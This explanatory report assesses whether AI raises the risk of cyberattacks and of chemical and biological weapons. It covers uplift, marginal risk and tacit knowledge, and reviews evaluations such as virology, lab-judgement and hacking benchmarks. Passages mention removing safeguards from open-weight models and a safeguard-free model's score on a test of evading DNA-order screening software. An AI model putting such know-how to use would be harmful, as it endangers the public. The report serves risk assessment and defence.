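# Misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons: the evidence of risk and the case for joint testing

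## The actors, the AI systems and the terms used

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. Security agencies are particularly concerned about its use to break into computers and to design or make chemical and biological weapons. In both cases, the question is whether AI lets more people, or less skilled people, do serious harm than could without it. A second, practical question depends on the first: whether testing a model before its release can reduce the danger. Governments have taken part in such tests since around the time of the 2023 Bletchley summit, an international meeting on AI safety in England.

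Official assessments are more confident about AI's effect on cyberattacks than about its effect on chemical and biological weapons. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (November 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI will probably increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors' work without much changing their goals. A month later it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. On chemical and biological weapons, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, guided by more than 100 experts, found substantial uncertainty in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* about how much AI adds to the overall risk.

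### Who might misuse AI

What AI adds depends on what a person or group already has. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives useful profiles of people who might seek chemical or biological weapons. One is a lone novice, who has the intent but little or no training in the field and few other resources. Another also works alone but has a doctorate in a relevant branch of biology and tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and is hard to pass on in writing. NIST points out that help from a model could reduce the need for collaborators, which matters because any collaborator might reveal the plan.

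Terrorist groups fit NIST's profile of an organised violent group with several members, some money and perhaps access to a suitable laboratory. They usually lack the teams of expert scientists, large budgets and specialised facilities that states have.

Criminal groups are involved mainly in cyberattacks. In January 2024 the NCSC placed cyber attackers in three tiers by skill and resources. The top tier contained a few highly capable states, which were well resourced and expert in both AI and cyber operations. The middle tier contained other capable states, companies that sell hacking services to states, and organised cybercrime groups, all skilled but short of some resources. The bottom tier contained hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and politically motivated "hacktivists", all with novice skills.

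People disagree about where in this order AI makes the most difference. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings Institution collection by American and Chinese specialists, warns that small groups without expertise may now be able to do what once took a military organisation. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, forecast that criminals would sell AI-enabled tools as a service, helping novices "from a low base", and that only the most capable states could use AI fully in advanced operations. Both views can be true, but a test that detects a modest gain for a very large number of weak attackers may miss a large gain for a few strong ones, and vice versa. States and other actors are also harder to separate than a list suggests. Qi Haotian, in the same Brookings collection, stresses that models, data, skilled people and computing services constantly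 move between them.

### Kinds of AI system

A *general-purpose model* is an AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, that can handle many kinds of tasks in text, code and images. It can explain a scientific paper, write a program or suggest why an experiment failed. An *agent* is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The difference matters most for cyberattacks, because the work happens on a computer and an agent can do it instead of only advising a person. In a laboratory, an agent still needs a person or automated equipment to do the physical work.

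A *biological design tool* is a specialised model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other molecules. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo, for example, designs new proteins. These tools used to require a specialist user. Developers have begun to add chat interfaces, and agents can now operate some of the tools for a user, but Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much easier these changes make the tools for untrained people to use.

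Chatbots and design tools also raise different concerns about biology. Steph Guerra (2026) of RAND, a US research organisation, names three: AI could help someone acquire a biological weapon, help them evade controls on materials, or produce designs with no counterpart in nature. The first two concerns apply mostly to chatbots and agents, and the third mostly to design tools. Someone able to exploit a novel design is more likely to be an expert than a beginner.

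Developers also release models in different ways. A *closed model* stays on computers the developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet, so the developer can watch for abuse, block an account or withdraw the model. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because the developer has released its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. Attackers can use it offline, where the developer cannot monitor them, users can remove its protections, and the developer cannot recall it. Open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). If that gap holds, any protection from keeping a model closed is temporary. Models might also be stolen. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours,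 lists theft among the ways a terrorist group might get hold of a powerful model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025.

### The stages of an attack

A cyberattack usually has several stages. The attacker finds a weakness, called a *vulnerability*, and gets in using code that takes advantage of it, called an *exploit*. The attacker then moves through the network towards something of value and takes or damages it. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) divides attacks into seven steps to judge what AI adds at each. This is sensible because a model may be good at finding flaws in code but poor at navigating an unfamiliar network. Many intrusions need no rare skill. The trade association techUK, in its summary of the *NCSC Annual Review*, reports that most successful attacks still rely on known vulnerabilities,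 weak passwords and other credentials, and deceiving staff.

A weapons effort has stages too: choosing an agent, obtaining the materials, making the weapon and delivering it. A chemical weapon harms people through its toxicity. A biological weapon carries a toxin or a disease-causing organism. If the disease passes from person to person, it can spread far beyond the place of release.

NIST sorts the obstacles an actor faces into technical, operational and motivational barriers. Technical barriers are the scientific difficulty of the work and the tacit knowledge it requires. Operational barriers include premises, equipment, money, time and the checks that suppliers make on their customers. Motivational barriers include the belief that the project is too hard and the fear of discovery. A model can clearly help with technical barriers, and although it cannot supply a laboratory, NIST says it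 might suggest substitutes for things an actor cannot get, or make the project seem more manageable.

Because an effort fails if any of its stages fails, help with one stage has a limited effect. If an effort has four stages, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the whole effort succeeds one time in sixteen. Help that makes one stage certain to succeed doubles that to one in eight, but most attempts still fail at one of the other three. If the actor has no chance of completing one stage, help with the others doesn't make the effort any more likely to succeed.

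### Uplift and marginal risk

*Uplift* is how much better a person does a task with AI than with the other resources available, usually the internet. Suppose 200 people who have never baked each try to make a loaf of sourdough bread. All of them may use the internet, and half may also ask a chatbot. If 20 of the 100 people without the chatbot succeed and 35 of the 100 with it succeed, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

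*Marginal risk* is the risk AI adds to what existing tools and information already allow. Unlike the uplift for each person, it depends on how many people try and whether equally helpful AI is already available. Suppose a town counts every loaf of bread as a harm, and two residents with ovens want to bake. If each has a 20% chance of producing a loaf without a chatbot and a 35% chance with one, the expected number of loaves rises from 0.4 (2 × 0.20) to 0.7 (2 × 0.35), so the chatbot adds 0.3. If the chatbot also makes baking look so easy that three more oven owners try, the expected number rises to 1.75 (5 × 0.35) and the chatbot adds 1.35, although the uplift for each baker is unchanged. If an equally helpful chatbot was already free to download, a new one adds nothing, even though people still bake better with it than with the internet alone.

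So a large uplift can go with a small marginal risk, or the reverse. The marginal risk depends on the point of comparison, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) deliberately leaves open. It may be older technology, closed models or some other reference point, so long as the analyst states it and also counts existing defences. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most current evaluations still do not systematically measure models against such baselines.

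The idea has a weakness even when analysts apply it properly. The same framework recommends lighter checks for open-weight models well below the frontier, on the grounds that they add little to what people can already get. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small, individually acceptable increases can add up to a large increase in total risk. Analysts could detect this by comparing each new model with the situation before any of these models existed, rather than with last month's model.

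### Dual use, safeguards and testing

Knowledge or tools are *dual use* when they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Developers mostly can't leave dangerous abilities out of AI systems, because the people who defend against attacks need the same ones. A security team has to find the flaws in its own software before an intruder does. The NCSC runs Project DROMOS, which uses advanced AI to look for vulnerabilities in British government code, and techUK reports that the pilot found hundreds of potential issues. The same search would give an attacker a list of ways in. In biology, a researcher who develops a vaccine or a diagnostic test needs to understand how a pathogen behaves, and so does someone who wants to make it more harmful.

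NIST sorts abilities into three groups: those with very few legitimate applications, those with important uses and serious potential for harm, and those with many everyday uses and some potential for misuse. Refusing to help with the first group blocks little legitimate work, but refusing everything that touches on security or microbiology would hurt defenders and researchers, possibly more than it would hurt attackers, who can turn to another model.

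*Safeguards* are the refusals, classifiers, monitoring and access limits meant to stop harmful use of a model. Models are trained to refuse certain requests. A classifier is a separate program that checks requests or answers for signs of misuse, and monitoring means checking for suspicious patterns across a user's activity. Access limits restrict some abilities to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Developers combine these measures because they expect each one to fail sometimes.

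A *capability evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, whether or not it would do so for an ordinary user. A model that refuses a question in public may still be able to answer it if someone bypasses or removes its safeguards, so evaluators measure abilities and safeguards separately. In *red-teaming*, people play the adversary to find out what a system could be made to do. *Pre-deployment testing* is such work done before a model is released to the public. It may show that the model has crossed a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that the developer has defined in advance and that triggers stronger safeguards.

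Evaluators cannot safely or lawfully test the most dangerous abilities directly. They use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and must then argue that success at the stand-in is evidence about the real task. That argument needs knowledge from both developers, who know their models best, and governments, which hold classified information about who might attack and how. NIST's draft therefore recommends that they assess the risk together.

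### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on misuse comes from several methods, which answer different questions.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Which barriers could AI lower, and which would remain? | How large the effect is |
| Tests of models alone | What can a model do in a set task? | Whether a person could turn that ability into harm |
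| Controlled trials with people | Do people do better with AI than without it? | Whether a harmless task stands in well for a dangerous one |
| Laboratory experiments | Do molecules, proteins or genomes that AI has designed work in reality? | Who else could repeat the work |
| Recorded misuse | What have attackers tried with AI, and with what success? | What nobody detected, and what would have happened without AI |
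| Expert forecasts | How likely do informed people think serious harm is? | Whether they are right |
| Audits of safeguards | How hard is it to get past the protections? | How many people would try |

Failing a test is often more informative than passing it. A model that cannot do one necessary step of a task is unlikely to complete the whole task, but a good score on that step does not show whether the model can do the others. NIST suggests that a developer who runs a yearly laboratory trial with people could use it to learn which skills decided the outcome, then write cheaper automated tests of those skills to run on every new model between trials.

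## The argument that AI lowers barriers, and the replies

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the line from his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

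1. Some people want to cause mass harm.
2. Most of them fail, or never try, because they lack the skill.
3. AI can supply the missing skill.
4. The other barriers, such as getting materials and avoiding the police, will not stop them.
5. So the risk of mass harm rises.

Few people reject every premise. Most of the dispute is about how much the risk rises, and for which kinds of attack.

### Motive and skill

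Some people do want to cause mass harm. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50. But there are few such cases. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there are fewer than a couple of dozen recorded biological attacks in history. Many more people have a motive for cyberattacks because cybercrime is profitable, but most criminals want money rather than mass harm.

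A lack of skill may not be what stops people from carrying out attacks. The United States awards nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Some cyberattackers also hold back by choice. *Misuse Risks*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, uses the term "cyberattack overhang" for attacks that states could carry out but so far have not.

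The record of trained biologists shows that very few of them want to kill people, but it is much weaker evidence about untrained people who do want to. Years of study put a person under supervision and give them a career to lose, so biologists may be unusually safe people to trust with this knowledge.

The risk also depends on how many people are capable of an attack. CeSIA cites an estimate by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that about 30,000 people had the skills to follow even basic virus-assembly protocols in 2022. If one person in a million wanted to start a pandemic, the expected number among those 30,000 would be 0.03, so probably nobody. If AI gave the same ability to 3 million people, the expected number would be three. The one-in-a-million rate and the 3 million are invented, and nobody has good figures for either, but the calculation shows why the rarity of past attacks is only partly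 reassuring.

### How small gains multiply

Suppose an attack has three steps, and a novice's chances of completing them are 70%, 50% and 20%. The chance of completing all three is the product, 7%. Now suppose AI multiplies the chance of success at a step by 1.4.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 7% |
| AI helps with every step | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.28 | about 19% |
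| AI cannot help with the last step | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.20 | about 14% |

A modest gain at every step almost triples the overall chance of success. Even if AI doesn't help with the hardest step, the chance doubles. Most attempts still fail in both cases.

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera uses the same arithmetic to make the sceptical case. Seven steps with a 50% chance of success each give less than a 1% chance overall, and Olvera argues that help with some of them leaves the odds extremely low. That is right if AI helps with only one step, as in the earlier four-stage example. But if AI raised all seven from 50% to 70%, the overall chance would be about 8%, roughly ten times the original figure. The disagreement is therefore about how many steps AI improves, and Olvera expects it to help a lot with planning and finding materials but much less with the physical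 work.

Multiplying the chances is only valid if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one tells you nothing about success at the next. Real steps are not like that, for several reasons:

- Ability is concentrated in certain people. If half of a group can do both of two steps and the other half can do neither, the success rate is 50% for each step and also 50% for the pair, where multiplication would give 25%.
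- People can try again. Someone with a 20% chance at a step has a 67% chance of at least one success in five independent tries, if they have the money, materials and time, and nobody notices.
- Mistakes carry over. A fault in early work may only show up at the end, so a success rate measured with sound starting materials will be too high for someone who made their own.
- The same AI model advises on every step, so a misunderstanding early in the project can spoil all the later advice.

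Multiplying the success rates of individual steps gives too low an estimate of the chance of completing them all when some people are good at most of the steps or can retry the ones they fail. The estimate can be too high when mistakes in one step carry over into later ones. Even so, the calculation explains a common pattern in experiments. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* uses it to explain why so few novices in a laboratory trial completed all the core tasks when many more completed individual ones.

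### Tacit knowledge

The best-known objection to the idea that AI can supply the missing skill comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University. She and a colleague interviewed former scientists, technicians and managers from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. In her view, the United States and the Soviet Union are the only states that succeeded in developing such weapons, and even their success was limited.

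In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes Vector, a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s. Its staff included leading virologists and were trained by weapons scientists from another institute, but they still needed about five years to learn the work. American veterans told her they had needed about two decades.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a case in which written instructions were not enough. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was to produce an anthrax weapon designed in Russia. The plant had samples and extensive protocols, but its staff could not produce the weapon until the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site took three more years.

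She divides tacit knowledge into several kinds. Some is personal, and a skilled technician may not know they have it. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation runs its work. Experience with one organism also helps little with another, so a group that switches organisms after a failure starts almost from scratch. An AI model can offer instructions and suggest why an experiment failed, but she argues that a novice cannot tell good advice from bad, and that even correct advice has to be adapted to local equipment and conditions.

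This is strong evidence that documents are not enough, but weaker evidence about AI. The Soviet and American programmes wanted to produce military weapons in quantity, and a small group might be satisfied with much less. The Soviet smallpox weapon is a reason not to dismiss the evidence, though, because smallpox spreads from person to person and the plant producing it still needed the designers' help. The scientists also had no adviser who could answer questions at any hour. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology had already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

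SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, goes further in a post titled *The myth of the tacit knowledge barrier*. After models beat most expert virologists on SecureBio's test of laboratory troubleshooting, Jasper Götting, a researcher there, suggested to Transformer that people may call this knowledge "tacit" because they need years of experience to hold so many scattered pieces of information in their heads and connect them, whereas a model can do this without that experience.

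If Götting is right, a lot of supposedly unwritten knowledge is written down, but in too many places for a person to collect. That is plausible for diagnosing a failed experiment, but less so for handling delicate materials, where a person has to see and feel what is happening. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would also object to the definition, because she criticises analysts who treat tacit knowledge as a set of tips that someone could put into words.

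*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined what participants in the Active Site trial asked mid-2025 models and how the models answered. The advice was frequently wrong, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding the novices back. Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, told Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the answers often "looked plausible but were wrong", which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that novices cannot judge advice. But better models can correct factual errors, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that advice had become more accurate by 2026. They still think tacit knowledge "goes a long way" towards making a laboratory procedure work. Nobody knows how often novices would fail if the advice were right.

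AI may also supply skills that are not hands-on. Biosecurity researchers used to say that chatbots "raise the floor" by helping novices, while biological design tools "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design more dangerous pathogens. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) argues that this division is breaking down, because coding agents could help people modify or build specialised biological tools. A less skilled person might then get a design that once required an expert, though someone would still have to physically make it.

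A weaker version of the argument avoids much of this dispute. Even if AI cannot replace an expert, it may increase the risk by making parts of the work faster, cheaper or less discouraging. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* calls this "reduced friction", and states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself.

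### Materials, secrecy and planning

An attacker with the right skills still faces operational barriers, such as getting materials, and secrecy makes the work harder. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that covert programmes organise themselves to avoid detection in ways that hinder learning. She cites Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo as cases suggesting that even the threat of an inspection or police activity can interrupt a programme. Export controls also force covert programmes to combine equipment and materials from different sources, which may not work well together.

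These barriers exist, but some are weaker than others. Transformer reported that no American rule in early 2026 required companies selling synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. The United States has since imposed new rules on such orders, according to a *Science* article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Automated laboratories that take instructions remotely reduce the need for practical skill, but many tasks are still too complicated to automate fully. An attacker also has to find out whether the product works. A University of Cambridge article on AI-enabled biological threats describes the move from design to the physical world as "a significant pinch point".

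AI might weaken some of these barriers too. Aum Shinrikyo made its nerve agent but, according to David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, failed to work out how to release it effectively. That was a failure of planning, and general-purpose models are good at planning. Götting notes that most biological evaluations test guidance on laboratory work and the operational side is less well understood. So the claim that other barriers will hold is partly untested.

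### What a claim of added risk has to show

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't establish how much risk a particular model adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a method for assessing this. They wrote it for open-weight models, but it works for any model.

An analyst first has to say who would attack, how, and with what resources. The next step is to describe how large the risk is without the model and what defences already exist. The analyst then needs evidence that the model adds to the risk despite those defences. Finally, the analyst considers how easily defenders could respond and states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the whole assessment.

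This test is demanding. A study does not pass it by showing that a chatbot gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen if the same information is on the internet, or if a lack of information was never the main obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study cannot show an increase in risk on its own, but is not necessarily flawed.

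They also worked through an example, the automated search for software vulnerabilities. They judged in February 2024 that open-weight models added little risk, because attackers had used such tools for years before large AI models appeared, defenders used them too, and companies paid outsiders to report flaws. But they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The NCSC has recently warned of a "major step change" in offensive capability, so an analyst today would have to redo the assessment instead of citing its result.

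The method has limits, some of which its authors point out. It does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and it cannot deal with threats nobody has thought of. It is also much easier to apply to cyberattacks, which are common enough to count, than to biological attacks. Analysts can get direct evidence of more biological attacks only after those attacks happen, so any earlier evidence has to be indirect, such as trials with harmless stand-ins.

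### Why the three fields differ

Attackers can try cyberattacks cheaply, repeat them and copy whatever works. If one attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts on different targets have a better than 99% chance of at least one success. CeSIA cites research from 2024 in which AI agents attacked websites for about $10 an attempt, roughly an eighth of the cost of human expertise. Prices and models have changed since, but a low success rate still offers little protection if trying again costs almost nothing. Most successful attacks do limited damage, so mass harm usually requires many of them or a critical target.

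Toxic chemicals do not reproduce, so the harm from a chemical weapon is limited by how much of the chemical the attackers have and how many people it reaches. Better knowledge helps them only as far as their supplies and equipment allow. A second attack needs more materials, and each purchase gives a supplier or the police another chance to notice.

A transmissible pathogen can do mass harm without large-scale production or repeated attacks. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. A rise from 7% to 19% in the example would matter much more for a pathogen than for an ordinary cyberattack because one success might be enough. This ability to spread also makes such a weapon unattractive to most attackers. CeSIA notes that states may find pandemic agents strategically useless because they are slow and indiscriminate, while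 terrorists might still want them.

### The focus on the lone attacker

Many researchers study whether AI could help one untrained person make a virus, partly because of the potential scale of a pandemic. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that the field concentrates too heavily on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states, terrorist groups, chemical weapons and explosives. Making a chemical weapon involves different technical steps from making a virus, so a test of one is a poor guide to the other. Some AI companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic, but give no details about chemical or explosive attacks.

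The arithmetic supports part of this criticism. A more skilled attacker whose chances at the three steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a 36% chance of succeeding overall. If AI again multiplies each chance by 1.4, up to a maximum of 1, the total rises to 70%, a gain of 34 percentage points compared with 12 for the novice. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. But there are far more novices, and a skilled attacker may need less help.

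Incentives may also influence which threats get attention. According to Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, the people who understand biological threats best mostly work in laboratories and government and do not write about them publicly. Advocacy and policy organisations do so instead, and they have incentives to emphasise worst cases. This is a reason to check their claims, but it does not show that the claims are wrong. Hersman and Nelson, like NIST, want governments and companies to assess the threats together. They also want tests to cover the more likely attacks, not only the most catastrophic ones.

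### Attack and defence

Defenders can use the same AI as attackers, and in cybersecurity they have some advantages. They have better access to their own systems, and they can use AI to watch for signs of an intrusion as well as to find flaws. But an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. CeSIA reasons that AI should in theory favour defence, since a perfectly secure system would have no flaws to find, but adds that many organisations struggle with even basic security.

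Once developers have written and tested a software patch, they can distribute it quickly and at almost no cost. The delay comes from owners who do not install it or who run old equipment they cannot easily update. This is why known vulnerabilities remain so useful to attackers. If AI helps everyone find flaws faster, defenders will gain only by installing patches faster too.

Vaccines are much slower. AI may speed up the design of a vaccine or drug, and Guerra, in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), hopes that it will shorten the search for new treatments. But developers still have to test a vaccine in people, manufacture it and deliver it while the disease keeps spreading. CeSIA cites an estimate that developing a new virus might cost about $100,000, while a vaccine against it could cost more than $1 billion. Those figures leave out the chance of failure, and most people with $100,000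 could not make a virus, but they suggest that relying on a response after an outbreak has begun is expensive.

Defence against a pathogen depends heavily on measures in place beforehand, such as checks on DNA orders, disease surveillance and a working public health system. Manheim says the "vast majority" of useful steps to reduce biological risk have nothing to do with AI. Disease surveillance and public health systems also protect people from natural outbreaks, so they are worth having even if AI helps attackers less than people fear.

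## Tests of what models can do on their own

Testers can partly check the disputed claim that AI can supply skills that attackers lack. They give a model a set of tasks, let it work without human help and compare its results with those of people. Models now beat experts on a written test of virology and can take over simulated company networks, but they are much worse at deciding which experiment to run next.

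### How testers build an evaluation

Specialists write the tasks and answers for these tests, and other specialists usually check them. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes a large test of life-science research. According to LabCritics' *LifeSciBench*, 173 scientists wrote its 750 tasks and 453 independent experts reviewed them.

Some tasks have one right answer. For others, graders award points against a list of criteria, about 25 per task in LifeSciBench. A score can therefore be either the share of tasks a model completes or the share of points it earns. A model that met 24 of 25 criteria on every task would earn 96% of the points but complete none of the tasks.

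Testers also need a *human baseline*, the score of people who attempt the same tasks. A model's score of 40% would be poor if experts scored 90% but impressive if they scored 20%. The baseline depends on who those people are, how long they have and whether they can look things up.

A model's score depends on what testers give it. They usually limit how many *tokens*, or short pieces of text, it can read and write. An agent also needs a *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it working through a long task. A low token limit or a poorly designed scaffold can make a capable model score poorly.

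Models do not give the same answer every time, so testers repeat each task. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, with ten runs of each. The average score can understate the danger in a cyberattack, because the attacker can retry and usually see which attempt worked. Extra attempts help less in biology, because a novice with ten conflicting explanations for a failed experiment can't easily tell which is right.

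Refusals complicate the scoring too. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit, found that two models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its tests, so it also calculates scores that exclude refused questions. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 24 right, it scores 60% by that method and 24% if refusals count as failures. The 60% is the better guide to what the model knows, unless the questions it refused were harder than the rest.

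### Virology

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Its questions ask why a laboratory procedure has gone wrong and how to fix it. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the test as an attempt to measure tacit knowledge, including the ability to interpret ambiguous results by eye. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Götting disagree about this kind of knowledge.

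The questions cover methods with dual-use potential and closely related methods, but no explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which need an image. Scores on the other 107 alone are not comparable with scores on the full test.

Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the same questions. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model OpenAI released that November scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%.

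Recent gains have been smaller and less even than earlier ones. Justen found that the best score on the VCT's text questions more than quadrupled among models released between November 2022 and April 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by about three percentage points on the full test. It did slightly better on a test about human pathogens, but worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

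These scores show that a model can often give correct advice where an expert with the internet could not, which supports Götting's view that much supposedly tacit knowledge is within a model's reach. They do not show that a model is a better virologist than a person. The experts got most of the questions wrong, yet people like them run successful laboratories, where they can repeat an experiment, examine their own samples and ask a colleague. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that novices cannot judge advice still applies, because a model that scores 61% gets almost four questions in ten wrong.

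Written tests can also contain shortcuts, such as wording that gives away the answer. SecureBio wrote a second version of the VCT to make shortcuts harder to use. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that version too, so shortcuts probably don't explain its result.

SecureBio tests what AI agents can do as well as what models know. In one evaluation, an agent has to rebuild published biological AI tools using only the scientific papers about them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 78% and 107% on these tasks, in some cases outperforming the original tools. This supports the argument by Righetti and colleagues that coding agents could help less skilled people use specialised biological software. The same version scored 69.8% on a test of evading the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. This test covers only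 the software, and a supplier may also check who the customer is.

### Judgement in the laboratory

Scientists also have to decide what to do next, and models are much weaker at this. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) drew 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. They gave each agent the records that existed at the time, but not the laboratory's decision, and asked it to commit to a next step. They scored its answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on the real decision.

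GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, met 40.5%. Three other agents scored between 18% and 30%. The agents were better at interpreting past experiments than at choosing new ones. They passed 47% of the criteria that required them to identify something, but only 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. No agent passed any of the thirteen criteria about which experiment should come first.

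The researchers then took five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had without giving the answer. The model made the right decision all five times, so it apparently had the knowledge but had not used it. If that holds more widely, a model would be more useful to an expert, who could supply such a hint, than to a novice, who would not know what to point out. Five tasks with one run each are thin evidence for this, though.

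There are reasons to treat the low scores with caution. The researchers made the test hard on purpose, reworking any task that a model passed easily. Their announcement gives no score for human scientists. A laboratory's decision is also not always the only sensible choice. Their company, Gamow Labs, offers to produce this kind of data for others, so it gains if models seem to need more.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026, with 100 routine tasks that require an agent to interpret raw experimental data. Many older tests use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, whereas everyday laboratory work includes failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. OpenAI reports progress from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but also areas where models still fall short. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*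 (2026) describes a test of similar judgement in computational biology, where an agent has to decide whether a pattern in the data is real or noise.

LabCritics reports that the best model at LifeSciBench's June launch, OpenAI's specialised GPT-Rosalind, passed 36.1% of tasks, up from 25.7% for GPT-5.5. The score is low, but the improvement is large, so models' poor judgement may not protect against misuse for long.

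### Chemistry

Some developers publish less about chemical weapons than about pandemics, as Hersman and Nelson complained. There is a public test of chemical reasoning for drug research, but it was not designed to measure weapons risk.

OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench in November 2026. The test has 99 problems from 117 papers and patents. A model may have to reconstruct a molecule from a drawing, explain experimental results or predict how a compound will behave. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit, compared with 58.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

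The total score hides a weakness like the one in LabBench. GPT-6 Astra was good at reconstructing molecules and explaining evidence, but worse at selecting compounds and predicting their numerical properties. It earned only about half the credit for selection and prediction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 推出 MedChemBench 基准，评估 AI 辅助药物研发能力*, a Chinese technology news report. According to the same report, OpenAI warned that models may have seen the published sources during training.

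The ability to reason about molecules is dual use, but a good MedChemBench score is weak evidence about chemical attacks. The benchmark's problems do not involve buying materials, producing a chemical in quantity or releasing it.

### Hacking tasks and the measure of task length

Cyber tests can come much closer to the real activity, because a model can carry out the whole task on a computer and the tester can see whether it worked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, has run such tests since 2023. In its simpler "capture-the-flag" challenges, the model must exploit a weakness in a small, isolated system to retrieve a hidden item. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's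 cyber capabilities*.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* converts results on narrow tasks like these into a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. AISI timed people on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then used each model's success rates on tasks of different lengths to estimate the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed in four out of five attempts at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, however long the model itself needs.

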